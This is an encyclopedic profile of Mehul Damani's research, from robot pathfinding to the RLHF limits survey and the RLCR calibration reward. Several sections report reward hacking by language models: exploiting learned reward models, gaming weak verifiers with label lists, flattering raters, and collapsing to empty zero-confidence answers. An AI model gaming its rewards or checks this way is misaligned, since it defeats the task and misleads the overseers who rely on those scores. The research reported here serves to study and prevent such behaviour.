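# Mehul Damani on the limits of RLHF and training calibrated reasoning

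## Damani's path from robot pathfinding to language models

Mehul Damani is a doctoral student in computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They work on reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial, error and numerical reward, and on its use in language models. Their best-known work is RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), a method they developed with Isha Puri and five other MIT researchers. It rewards a language model for answering correctly and for accurately stating its confidence in its answers. Damani and 31 co-authors also wrote a 2023 survey of the flaws of training on human judgments. Damani has also worked on using a model's estimated chance of success to decide how much computation to use on a question.

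Damani's CV lists a degree in mechanical engineering from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore (2018–2022) and student jobs on satellite sensors and a high-altitude balloon. From April 2020 they were a research intern with Guillaume Sartoretti, whose laboratory at the National University of Singapore studies teams of robots. From January 2021 they also worked remotely with Lerrel Pinto at New York University on automatically generating training curricula for agents that learn to reach goals. Damani began a doctorate at MIT under Jacob Andreas in August 2022.

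In their second year there, around 2023–24, Damani wrote on a personal page that they wanted to build generally capable reinforcement learning systems "aligned with human values and goals". They also listed cooperation among agents, warehouse automation and traffic signals as interests. Their papers from 2025 onwards are mostly about language models.

Between his work on robots and RLCR, Damani co-wrote papers on social dilemmas and test-time training. In a social dilemma, each agent's self-interest leaves the whole group worse off. *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues) studies binding agreements to transfer reward between agents. *Mitigating Generative Agent Social Dilemmas* (Yocum, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2023) reports preliminary evidence from Minecraft that contracts also help agents built on language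 models. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2025) tests temporarily updating a model's parameters while it works on an unfamiliar task. This raised accuracy as much as sixfold over only showing the model examples, according to MIT's *Study could lead to LLMs that are better at complex reasoning* (2025).

### Policy and reward in a crowded warehouse

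The robot work is a good place to learn the vocabulary because its setup can be written down in full. *PRIMAL2* (Damani, Luo and colleagues, 2020) studies lifelong pathfinding, in which many robots share a warehouse floor and each receives a new destination as soon as it reaches its last one. The paper models the floor as a grid. At every timestep, each agent (robot) moves one cell north, south, east or west, or waits. Performance is measured by throughput, the number of destinations the team reaches per timestep.

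Corridors one cell wide make this hard. If two agents enter from opposite ends, neither can get through. A central planner can avoid this by working out all the routes together, but the number of joint possibilities grows exponentially with the number of agents. PRIMAL2 has no central planner when it runs. Each agent chooses its moves using its own policy, here a neural network that takes in the agent's surroundings and outputs a probability for each of the five moves.

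Those surroundings are an 11 × 11 window centred on the agent. The agent receives it as a stack of maps showing obstacles, nearby agents and their goals, its own goal if it is in range, and the shortest-path distance to that goal from every free cell in the window. Computing the distance map requires a floor plan, so it gives the agent some information about the world beyond the window. Three more maps show the neighbours' predicted positions over the next three steps, assuming each takes its own shortest path. The rest show where each nearby corridor leads and whether an agent inside is heading for the near entrance.

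The reward function is the rule that scores what the agent does, and in PRIMAL2 it is three numbers that the researchers wrote by hand:

- −0.3 for every timestep away from the goal
- +5 for reaching the goal
- −2 for a collision

Without the discount on later rewards, an agent that arrives on its tenth step receives nine penalties and the prize, for a total of 2.3, while one that arrives on its twentieth step receives a total of −0.7.

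Training turns these scores into behaviour by way of a second output of the network, a running estimate $V$ of the total reward still to come. After each move the algorithm computes the advantage,

$$A = r + 0.95\,V_{\text{next}} - V_{\text{now}},$$

where $r$ is the reward just received and 0.95 is the discount. Suppose the estimate was 2.0 before a move and 2.6 after it, and the move cost the usual 0.3. Then $A$ is 0.17. The move turned out slightly better than expected, and training makes it a little more probable in that situation. A negative advantage makes it less probable.

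With reward alone, the agents learned to take their own shortest paths without regard for the others, because an agent that waits four steps to let another out of a corridor loses 1.2 in reward, and the time saved counts toward the other agent's score. Damani and colleagues note that cooperation could have earned every agent more in the long run, but the agents did not learn to cooperate. The researchers concluded that rewards could not effectively capture the habits they wanted.

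So the researchers taught those habits by other means. In about half of the training episodes, the agents learned by imitating ODrM\*, a central planner that solved the maze with full knowledge of it. Training raised the probability of each move the planner had made. The researchers also set two conventions. An agent must not enter a corridor while another is coming the other way, and it must not turn back inside a corridor unless there is a deadlock. Moves that broke a convention counted as invalid, like walking into a wall, and a supervised loss separate from the reward lowered their probability. By the end, more than 99.5% of the chosen moves were valid.

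SocialLight, a 2023 traffic-signal system that Damani built with Harsh Goel, Yifeng Zhang and Sartoretti, dealt with a similar problem differently, through the learning signal. It estimates how much each junction's own action contributed to traffic in its neighbourhood and uses that estimate in training.

Training PRIMAL2 took about ten hours on one workstation, with eight agents in each simulated world. The researchers tested the policy on teams of up to 2,048 agents. The table gives average throughput on standard benchmark maps. Windowed-PBS plans all agents' paths centrally, but only a few steps ahead. *PRIMAL* (2018), the predecessor of PRIMAL2, already combined reinforcement learning with imitation learning but did badly in dense corridors.

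| Planner | Warehouse, 4–64 agents | Warehouse, 128–512 | Warehouse, 1,024–2,048 | Maze, 4–64 | Maze, 128–512 | Maze, 1,024–2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODrM\* | 0.17 | timed out | timed out | 0.21 | timed out | timed out |
| Windowed-PBS | 0.18 | 1.95 | timed out | 0.26 | 1.08 | timed out |
| PRIMAL | 0.08 | 0.74 | 2.10 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| PRIMAL2 | 0.17 | 1.49 | 3.36 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 1.05 |

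Damani and colleagues describe PRIMAL2's throughput as comparable to that of central planners. That is fair for small teams in warehouses but overstates the result for mid-sized teams in mazes, where windowed-PBS reached nearly twice as many goals. PRIMAL2's main advantage was speed. It generally replanned in under a second, while windowed-PBS took more than ten times as long for moderate and large teams and reached the 60-second limit for the largest. Part of that gap comes from the test, which made windowed-PBS replan whenever any agent reached a goal. In a big team, that happens at nearly every step. In a one-shot version of the task, where each agent has a single goal, the independence of PRIMAL2's agents also led to longer paths. With 64 to 256 agents, its paths were 75–125% longer than ODrM\*'s.

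Removing the conventions reduced throughput by only around 10% in teams of 128 or more, and hardly at all in teams of up to 64. PRIMAL2 beat its predecessor by 60% in the largest warehouse tests, so the richer set of maps probably accounts for much of the improvement, though the two comparisons cover different environments.

*PRIMAL3* (He, Duhan and colleagues, 2026), a successor from Sartoretti's laboratory that did not involve Damani, has since handled a much larger team of 100,000 agents on the one-shot problem. The paper also lists newer search-based planners among the strongest methods for large teams, so central planning scaled poorly in 2020 partly because of the planners available at the time.

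### Where the reward comes from

A programmer can write a reward by hand when a computer can test whether the goal has been met, as with "the robot is on this cell". Nobody can write such a test for "this summary is helpful". Language models still fit the same scheme, with the model as the policy and text as its output, and training makes high-scoring text more likely, but it is hard to decide where the score should come from.

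Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets its reward signal from people. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023), a survey that Damani co-wrote, describes the procedure in three steps, starting from a model that has already learned to produce text.

1. The model generates outputs and people judge them. For a chatbot, a person typically reads two conversations and picks the better one.
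2. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these judgments. In the usual version for pairs, it gives each output a score, and the difference between two scores fixes the predicted chance that a person prefers the first. If the scores are 2 and 1, that chance is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices that people made.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to score well with the reward model, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

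In practice, developers repeat the cycle. The method is attractive because people find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one, or to write a formula for one. Compared with a crude hand-written rule, it also lowers the risk of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. But the policy is trained on a prediction of human approval, and people can approve of wrong answers or reject correct ones.

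Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains models on tasks whose correct answers are already known, so no human judgment is needed. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name for a method that keeps the objective of RLHF but replaces the reward model with a checking function. Earlier researchers had already done this, but only for mathematics. In the basic form, the reward is 1 when the model's answer $y$ is equivalent to the reference answer $y^*$ and 0 otherwise. As *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) points out, this removes the cost and subjectivity of collecting preferences and the need to train a reward model. However, RLVR applies to a narrower range of tasks, because some, such as writing a letter of condolence, have no reference answer.

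RLVR resembles PRIMAL2's reward more than RLHF does, because a fixed rule assigns the points. It also has a similar blind spot, since a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 on average, so any guess that might be right scores better on average than abstaining. In *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* (2026), Damani told MIT EECS that the standard approach "gives the model no incentive to express uncertainty". *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes RLVR as a leading way to improve models at mathematics and code, and lists less frequent abstention and poorer calibration among its side effects.

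### Calibration

A model's stated confidence is the number between 0 and 1 that it gives with each answer as the chance that the answer is right. The model is well calibrated if these numbers match how often its answers are right. For example, about 80% of the answers it marks 0.8 should be right.

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the answers into groups by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

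$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|.$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$, $N$ is the total, and a perfect score is 0. If a model gives ten answers, each with a stated confidence of 0.9, and six are right, there is one group with an accuracy of 0.6, and the ECE is 0.3. If it gives ten more answers at 0.5 and five are right, the second group has no gap, and the ECE for all twenty is 0.15.

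Calibration is different from accuracy. A model that gets 95 out of 100 questions right but states 0.5 confidence in each answer is very accurate and badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.45. A model that gets 20 right and states 0.2 confidence in each answer is usually wrong but perfectly calibrated. Improving one also doesn't guarantee improving the other. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that neural networks' calibration got worse as they made fewer classification errors.

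The same split appears in language models. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of one model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The copy trained with RLVR answered 63.0% correctly and had an ECE of 0.37, while the copy trained with RLCR answered 62.1% correctly and had an ECE of 0.03. The RLVR model's ECE equals its error rate, as it would if the model claimed complete certainty in every answer.

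A low ECE can make a model look more useful than it is. A model that is right on 60% of questions could give every answer a confidence of 0.6 and have an ECE of 0, but users couldn't tell from those scores which answers to distrust.

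## The 2023 survey of the limits of learning from human feedback

The 2023 survey that Damani co-wrote lists poor calibration among RLHF's problems, though only as a minor item. It draws on more than 250 papers to catalogue what can go wrong with the method, which was then the standard way to finish training chatbots such as GPT-4 and Claude. Stephen Casper and Xander Davies organised the project and did most of the writing. Damani, the seventeenth of 32 authors, is one of a large group credited with helping to write and plan the paper. The credits don't divide the work any further, so the arguments below belong to the whole group. Andi Peng and Stewart Slocum, who were also in that group, later worked with Damani on language models.

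### Tractable and fundamental problems

The survey covers 23 problems, grouped by the stage of training at which they arise. A problem counts as fundamental if overcoming it would take a method other than RLHF, although better practice may still reduce it. A problem counts as tractable if developers could solve it within RLHF, for instance by choosing and training evaluators more carefully.

| Stage | Tractable | Fundamental | Example of a tractable problem | Example of a fundamental problem |
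|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 6 | 4 | Careless mistakes | Work too hard for people to judge |
| Reward model | 1 | 4 | Cost of testing the reward model | One reward for people who disagree |
| Policy | 4 | 2 | Loss of variety | Bad behaviour in new situations despite correct rewards |
| Reward model and policy together | 2 | 0 | Errors that build up as the two interact | None |

Casper and colleagues call the distinction between tractable and fundamental problems soft and describe five of the 23 classifications as marginal. Some of the labels are hard to reconcile with the definition. They class careless mistakes as tractable, but concede in the appendix that nobody can fully eliminate them. They also class the vulnerability of policies to deliberate attack as tractable, although attempts to guarantee robustness against realistic attacks had failed in practice. They class the inability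 of one reward to represent a diverse society as fundamental, but describe it in the appendix as a limit of AI alignment in general, so giving up RLHF would not solve it. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) lists a reward model's failure to generalise as tractable in its summary of the survey, which labels it fundamental.

The labels are most useful as a rough guide to whether spending more money and care on the same procedure would be enough to solve a problem. They are a poor guide to whether a different source of reward would help, which depends on whether the problem comes from the human judges, the network that imitates them, or optimisation itself.

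### Work that evaluators cannot check

Suppose a model writes two proofs, one correct but dense and the other fluent but with a false step in the middle. An evaluator who can follow neither will probably pick the fluent one. The reward model then learns to give fluent proofs higher scores, and the policy learns to write more fluently without making fewer false steps. Training evaluators better helps only until the model's proofs become too hard for them to check.

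*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, points out that labellers may also give low marks to correct answers they don't understand, which discourages the model from producing anything beyond their grasp. Training makes the mistakes that evaluators catch rarer but keeps rewarding the ones they miss, so Casper and colleagues expect many of RLHF's failures to be ones that people struggle to notice.

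Comparisons also carry little information, even when people judge honestly. In an example from the survey, evaluators always value answers of type A at 1. They value answers of type B at 10 in 40% of cases, but overlook the merit of the rest and value them at 0. They value type B at 4 on average, yet type A wins 60% of the comparisons. A standard reward model fitted to those choices would score A higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. Asking for numerical ratings would reveal the size of the preference, but ratings take more effort and evaluators use the scale inconsistently. Casper and colleagues class this trade-off between the richness of feedback and the effort of collecting it as fundamental.

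### One reward for people who disagree

In three RLHF projects cited in the survey, evaluators agreed with each other or with the researchers only 63% to 77% of the time. Some of that disagreement comes from carelessness, but some reflects real differences in what people want, and the usual reward model treats all of it as noise.

Suppose 70 of 100 evaluators prefer short answers and 30 prefer long ones. The reward model fits this perfectly by scoring short answers about 0.85 higher, which predicts a 70% chance that a random evaluator prefers the short one. But the policy is trained to maximize its score and gets no extra reward for matching the proportions. Ignoring the penalty for drifting from the original model, it scores highest by giving everybody short answers.

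This problem seems largely unchanged since 2023. *Position* (2025), a paper on the trade-offs in RLHF, cites a proof that a single reward model cannot capture diverse preferences, and audits in which RLHF-trained models disproportionately favoured majority viewpoints. It also cites evidence that such models often sacrifice truthfulness to agree with the user, partly because raters reward flattery.

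### Exploiting the reward model

Evaluators see only a small sample of text, nearly all of it readable, but a reward model assigns a score to any string of words. Most possible strings are gibberish, and some get high scores by accident. Reinforcement learning searches for high scores, so it tends to find these strings. According to the survey, language models often drift into nonsense when developers leave out the penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty keeps the language model's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, but it doesn't make the scores for that text more accurate.

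Less obvious errors remain after training on human feedback. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that reward models often pick up features that merely correlate with approval. Even a reward model that predicted approval perfectly could reward answers that people like but that don't benefit them.

Training the reward model and the policy together can make such errors worse. Suppose the reward model slightly overrates bullet points. The policy uses more of them until both answers in every comparison are bulleted, and people can no longer show that they prefer prose. Developers can collect new comparisons as the policy changes, but doing so too often wastes labels, and waiting too long leaves the policy producing answers that the reward model scores unreliably. Casper and colleagues regard both problems as tractable.

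### Loss of variety, and calibration

Reinforcement learning rewards a policy for giving high-scoring answers as often as possible, so a small but steady advantage in score can lead the policy to drop every alternative. The survey uses the common term for this, mode collapse. It is harmful when the mix of outputs matters, as with the balance of men and women in a set of generated stories. It can help in other cases, since an assistant that is 90% sure of "yes" does better to answer "probably" every time than to say "yes" nine times in ten and "no" the tenth.

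The survey's discussion of policies includes two remarks relevant to calibration and overconfidence. In the passage on mode collapse, Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that RLHF harmed GPT-4's calibration on question answering. Their explanation for mode collapse concerns how often a model produces each answer, not the confidence it states in writing. They also say that if the original model's confident-sounding text is more often correct, the reward model will learn that sounding confident is good, and training will reinforce that tone.

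Both remarks illustrate problems that the survey labels tractable. It suggests addressing them with better starting models and with training methods that aim for a target distribution of outputs. It also recommends tracking uncertainty about the learned reward, but it does not propose rewarding a model for stating its confidence accurately.

### Remedies and disclosure

Most remedies within RLHF try to make better use of the feedback. Evaluators can mark individual passages or steps of a solution instead of whole answers, and AI tools can help them judge. Developers can score several objectives separately, or train several reward models and treat disagreement among them as a warning. They can also replace some of the reinforcement learning with supervised training on carefully chosen examples.

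The survey was cautious about using AI to help with judging, which has since become common. It cites three sets of experiments in which people disagreed with the AI's feedback up to 10%, 22% and 46% of the time. Developers would also need a way to know whether the AI judge was aligned.

For the fundamental problems, Casper and colleagues recommend layers of other safeguards, including adversarial testing, outside audits and interpretability research, which studies how models work internally. Layers help most when they fail in different ways, but the researchers acknowledge that such safeguards may be hard to find because many of the problems are not unique to RLHF.

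It also sets out what companies should disclose to the public or to auditors:

- how they chose and trained evaluators, selected the examples, and checked the quality of the feedback
- how the reward model handles disagreement, and what happened when testers tried to break it
- tests of the policy for risky abilities, such as deceiving people
- audits, expected failures, and plans for monitoring the model after release

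Companies could show sensitive details to auditors in private. A reader commenting on *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF*, the survey's announcement on the forum LessWrong, objected that the case for transparency applied equally to other safety methods. One of the survey's authors agreed that the main advantages were not unique to RLHF, but said that some items on the list were specific to it. That seems right, most clearly for the items about reward models.

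### RLHF's merits and the survey's critics

The survey presents RLHF as likely to stay important and does not advise abandoning it. It credits the method with "clear advantages for aligning AI systems with human goals" and a key part in building the best language models of the time. It also quotes Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper that prototyped the method, who called it a "basic solution" that would make harder alignment problems easier to work on. Casper's personal view was gloomier. A September 2023 summary by Casper describes growing "more uncertain" about whether the use of RLHF in released models was a sign of a healthy field, since the companies' own tests had missed many failures.

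Other critics thought the survey's list of problems was too narrow. In *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025) object that the challenges concern only the technical side of training and leave out how people use the resulting systems. They argue that evaluators judge isolated examples, while many harms depend on the setting in which people use a model. They call RLHF "deeply insufficient" for safe and ethical AI. The survey is closer to this view than the criticism suggests, because it also says that RLHF needs other safeguards and has a section on governance, which discusses the pay of Kenyan data workers. Its 23 problems include failures after release, such as deliberate attacks on a model, though the survey acknowledges that its focus is technical.

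Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues published an earlier version of the critique, *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* (2024), which bears more directly on Damani's later work. They argue that expressing appropriate uncertainty requires introspection, which language models by themselves lack, so "I'm not sure" is merely a likely phrase. That may be true of models trained only to please raters, but it is too strong as a general claim about calibration. RLCR brought stated confidence close to accuracy on HotpotQA, whether or not the model introspects.

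### What checkable rewards changed

RLHF is still widely used, and *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it a cornerstone of the training that follows pretraining. For mathematics and code, however, developers have largely turned to RLVR, partly because of the reward hacking that the survey described. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek used fixed rules to reward its model's reasoning because its researchers had seen policies exploit learned reward models in large training runs. They used a preference-based reward for general helpfulness only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use led to reward hacking. Another DeepSeek model, acting as judge, produced the 66,000 preference pairs behind the helpfulness reward, so even this part of the training used little direct human feedback.

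When answers can be checked reliably, RLVR avoids the problems of evaluators who cannot follow the work, disagreement among evaluators, and errors in a learned reward model. Reward hacking can still occur. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) described rule-based checks as "resistant to manipulation or exploitation", but later experiments show that this was too optimistic.

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models descriptions of trains, some heading east and some west, and asked for a rule that separated them, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". Some models just listed which trains went east. A checker that tests only whether each train gets the correct label accepts the list. To catch this, the researchers checked each answer again after renaming the trains, which breaks a list but not a real rule. GPT-5-mini took the shortcut 0 times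 at low reasoning effort, 32 times at medium and 84 times at high. The GPT-4 models, which had not had RLVR training, never took it.

Those models differ in many other ways, so a controlled experiment gives stronger evidence. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of one model, changing only the checker. With the weak checker, a gap between the reward and the score under renaming opened midway through training and kept growing. When the checker included the renaming, the gap stayed near zero. All of this evidence comes from one family of puzzles, but it shows that a checkable reward can teach the shortcut and that a better check can prevent it.

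A rising reward can also hide falling accuracy. Let $p$ be the share of answers that the checker accepts and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the checker never rejects a correct answer, the share of correct answers is $p(1-q)$. Suppose $p$ rises from 50% to 70% during training while $q$ rises from 10% to 50%. The reward rises by 20 points, but correct answers fall from 45% to 35%. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that detecting this in general requires information about correctness from outside the training record, because the checker returns 1 for both right answers and accepted wrong ones. When they audited some accepted answers and used the results to correct a language model's training, accuracy rose again.

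The survey's warning about imperfect rewards therefore applies to RLVR too, with the checker in place of the reward model. The mechanism behind the loss of variety also carries over, because it needs only a score to maximise. Calibration remains a problem because RLVR rewards guessing. RLVR also adds a new kind of fault, ordinary software bugs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) gives the example of a checker that runs only the tests visible to the model, so it can reward code that fails at the task.

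For open-ended tasks, some researchers use a rubric, a list of criteria that an AI judge marks as met or not. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a weak judge, which agreed with a reference panel 76–82% of the time, with a stronger one that agreed 92% of the time. The stronger judge reduced hacking but did not eliminate it. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes how researchers have also added learned preference models or AI judges to rule-based checks to catch answers that follow an instruction literally but miss its purpose. This makes training more expensive and brings back the learned judges that RLVR was meant to avoid.

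## A training reward for correct answers and accurate confidence

Damani told MIT EECS that a model trained with RLVR "naturally learns to guess when it is unsure." RLCR adds one term to the reward to encourage accurate confidence. Damani and Puri led the work jointly, and the team presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

### How the reward works

The model writes an answer and a stated confidence $q$. Let $c$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Damani and colleagues set the reward to

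$$R = c - (q - c)^2.$$

The second term is the Brier score, the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome. A right answer therefore earns $1-(1-q)^2$, or $2q - q^2$, and a wrong one earns $-q^2$. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p(2q - q^2) - (1-p)q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The first part, $p^2$, grows with the chance that the answer is right. The second penalizes misstating that chance. The table shows the calculation for an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

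| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |

Honest confidence earns 0.36 and a claim of certainty earns 0.20. RLVR would pay 0.60 on average in every row.

RLCR still rewards guessing. A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.09 on average if the model states 30% confidence, while a non-answer with confidence 0 earns nothing. But RLCR should lead the model to report low confidence in such guesses. In one example, the researchers asked who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The RLVR model and the RLCR model both named the wrong person, but the first gave its confidence as 100% and the second as 25%. The RLCR model also wrote that the person it had named was not well known in oceanography.

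### Why the choice of scoring rule matters

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that its expected value is best when the stated confidence equals the true probability. This alone does not reward correct answers, because a language model chooses its answer as well as its confidence. It can give an answer that is certain to be wrong, state a confidence of 0, and receive the best possible score.

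If the reward were only the negative Brier score, a model with a 60% chance of being right would earn −0.24 on average even if it reported 60% confidence. A nonsense answer with confidence 0 would earn 0, the highest possible score. Damani and colleagues tried this reward on a model already trained with RLVR. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with confidence 0, and its accuracy fell to zero.

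Adding a reward for correctness solves the problem only if the scoring rule cannot outweigh it. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, penalises a model by $-\ln$ of the probability it gave to what actually happened. With this in place of the Brier score, honest confidence earns

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

on average. At $p = 0.8$ that is 0.30, but at $p = 0.6$ it is −0.07, so a deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0 pays better.

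The researchers checked this with a toy task. The model saw up to five draws from a hidden distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also answer −1, which was never right, and report zero confidence. Trained with the log score, it gave that answer almost every time and got nothing right. Trained with the Brier score, it made real predictions and got 34.4% right, with an ECE of 0.02. On HotpotQA, however, the model trained with the log score did not fail this way. It reached 59.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.07, both slightly worse than RLCR's results.

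RLCR gives the Brier score a weight of 1, the largest weight for which an answer more likely to be right never earns less on average. With weight $k$, a model that reports its true probability $p$ of being right earns an average of $p - kp(1-p)$. At $k = 1$ this is $p^2$, which always rises with $p$. At $k = 2$ it is $p(2p-1)$, which is negative whenever the model is less than 50% likely to be right.

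### What the theorem leaves open

Damani and colleagues prove that, for any given answer, the expected RLCR reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the chance that the answer is right. They also prove that, among answers whose confidence is accurate in this sense, the expected reward is highest for the one most likely to be right. Both results follow from the formula for the expected reward, $p^2 - (q-p)^2$, where $p$ is the chance that the answer is right and $q$ is the stated confidence. The researchers extend the results to other bounded proper scoring rules, if the reward for correctness is large enough.

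This is a theorem about the best policy. It doesn't show that training will find that policy, or that a model calibrated on one kind of question will stay calibrated on another. MIT EECS overstated the result when it wrote that this type of reward "guarantees" accurate and well-calibrated models.

The theorem also doesn't show how well a model will learn to solve hard problems. The reward for a right answer exceeds the reward for a wrong one by $2q$, so the difference is 1.8 at a confidence of 0.9 but only 0.2 at a confidence of 0.1. Under RLVR, the difference is always 1. Once a model has learned to state low confidence on difficult questions, RLCR gives it less incentive to solve them than RLVR does. That could reduce accuracy in practice, even though the policy that maximizes expected reward is also the most accurate.

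### Training on missing evidence and mathematics

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. Damani and colleagues trained separate copies on HotpotQA and on Big-Math, a collection of mathematics problems.

A HotpotQA question normally comes with ten paragraphs, two of which contain the facts needed to answer it. For training, the researchers gave each question eight paragraphs. A third of the 20,000 questions kept both useful paragraphs, a third kept one and a third kept neither, so the model regularly had little basis for an answer. They also took 15,000 Big-Math problems with numerical answers, which a program can check almost perfectly.

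The model wrote 32 responses to each question, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely. Each response contained reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence level. For comparison, the researchers trained other copies of the model with RLVR and asked them for their confidence after they had answered. They also trained a second seven-billion-parameter model as a classifier, which read the RLVR model's solutions and predicted whether they were right.

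| Training data | Method | Accuracy | ECE | Out-of-domain accuracy | Out-of-domain ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Base model, tested on HotpotQA | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA | RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | RLVR + classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| None | Base model, tested on mathematics | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
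| Big-Math | RLVR | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Big-Math | RLVR + classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.33 |
| Big-Math | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

RLCR achieved its low ECE on HotpotQA with little or no loss of accuracy, since the 0.9-point difference from RLVR is well within the margin of error of about three points for each figure. These test questions included both useful paragraphs. On questions with evidence removed, as in training, RLCR had an ECE of 0.08 and RLVR had 0.54.

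MIT EECS reported that RLCR cut calibration error "by up to 90 percent". That figure is close to the best result, on HotpotQA, where the error was 92% lower than with RLVR. The reduction was 62% on mathematics, and 54% and 49% on the two sets of out-of-domain tests.

Puri told MIT EECS that ordinary reinforcement learning "actively hurts" calibration, but in the main experiments it did so only on out-of-domain tasks. ECE on those tasks rose from 0.40 to 0.46 after training on HotpotQA and from 0.45 to 0.49 after training on mathematics. On the tasks the models had trained on, RLVR lowered ECE. On HotpotQA, the model's confidence rose, but its accuracy rose more.

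The average out-of-domain ECE of 0.21 is still large, and it combines underconfidence on some datasets with overconfidence on others. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, the HotpotQA-trained RLCR model got 91.3% right but had an ECE of 0.30, so it was badly underconfident. RLVR did better there, with an ECE of 0.09, because its usual near-certain confidence suited an easy test. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, the RLCR model got 12.1% right and was overconfident, with an ECE of 0.34, though RLVR's was 0.88. RLCR came close to its HotpotQA result only on the trivia set TriviaQA, with an ECE of 0.06.

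The model's confidence was also sometimes inconsistent across answers. If a question has one right answer, the confidences a model gives to competing answers should sum to no more than 1. The RLCR model's sums clustered around 1 on HotpotQA but exceeded it on unfamiliar datasets, though by less than the RLVR model's did.

After training on HotpotQA, RLCR had higher out-of-domain accuracy than RLVR (56.2% against 53.9%), but almost all of the difference came from two sets of mathematics problems. After training on mathematics, RLCR was 1.6 points behind RLVR out-of-domain, so the results don't show a general gain in accuracy.

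The classifier was a strong competitor on familiar tasks. On mathematics it matched RLCR's ECE and was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The standard measure AUROC gives the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so random guessing would score 0.5. The classifier scored 0.78 and RLCR 0.67. But RLCR needed only one model, and its calibration usually carried over better to new datasets.

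### How much the written analysis helps

RLCR changes both the reward and what the model writes, so Damani and colleagues tested the two changes separately on the HotpotQA-trained models. When they told the RLCR model to skip its analysis of uncertainty, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and from 0.21 to 0.26 out of domain. Its responses shrank from 249 tokens, or pieces of text, to 113. When they asked the RLVR model to write an uncertainty analysis, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. Most of the benefit therefore came from the reward, although the model that skipped its analysis had written one throughout training.

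The analyses did contain useful information. Classifiers with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters judged answers better when trained on RLCR responses, with the confidence numbers removed, than when trained on RLVR responses. The advantage disappeared at seven billion parameters, probably because a larger classifier can find the same warning signs in the solution itself.

### Other models and a warm-up that backfired

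Results varied across other models. With OLMo-2-7B, RLCR's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09, against 0.38 for RLVR, at almost the same accuracy. With the newer Qwen3-8B, the gap was much smaller, at 0.23 against 0.36. RLCR's ECE on that model was lower out of domain, at 0.17, against 0.29 for RLVR.

On mathematics, the model's analyses were often generic and gave little detail on particular steps in the solution. Damani and colleagues tried to improve them with supervised training on 500 analyses written by DeepSeek-R1 before reinforcement learning. This lowered ECE to 0.08 on mathematics and 0.18 out-of-domain, the best calibration of any model trained on mathematics. But out-of-domain accuracy fell to 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%.

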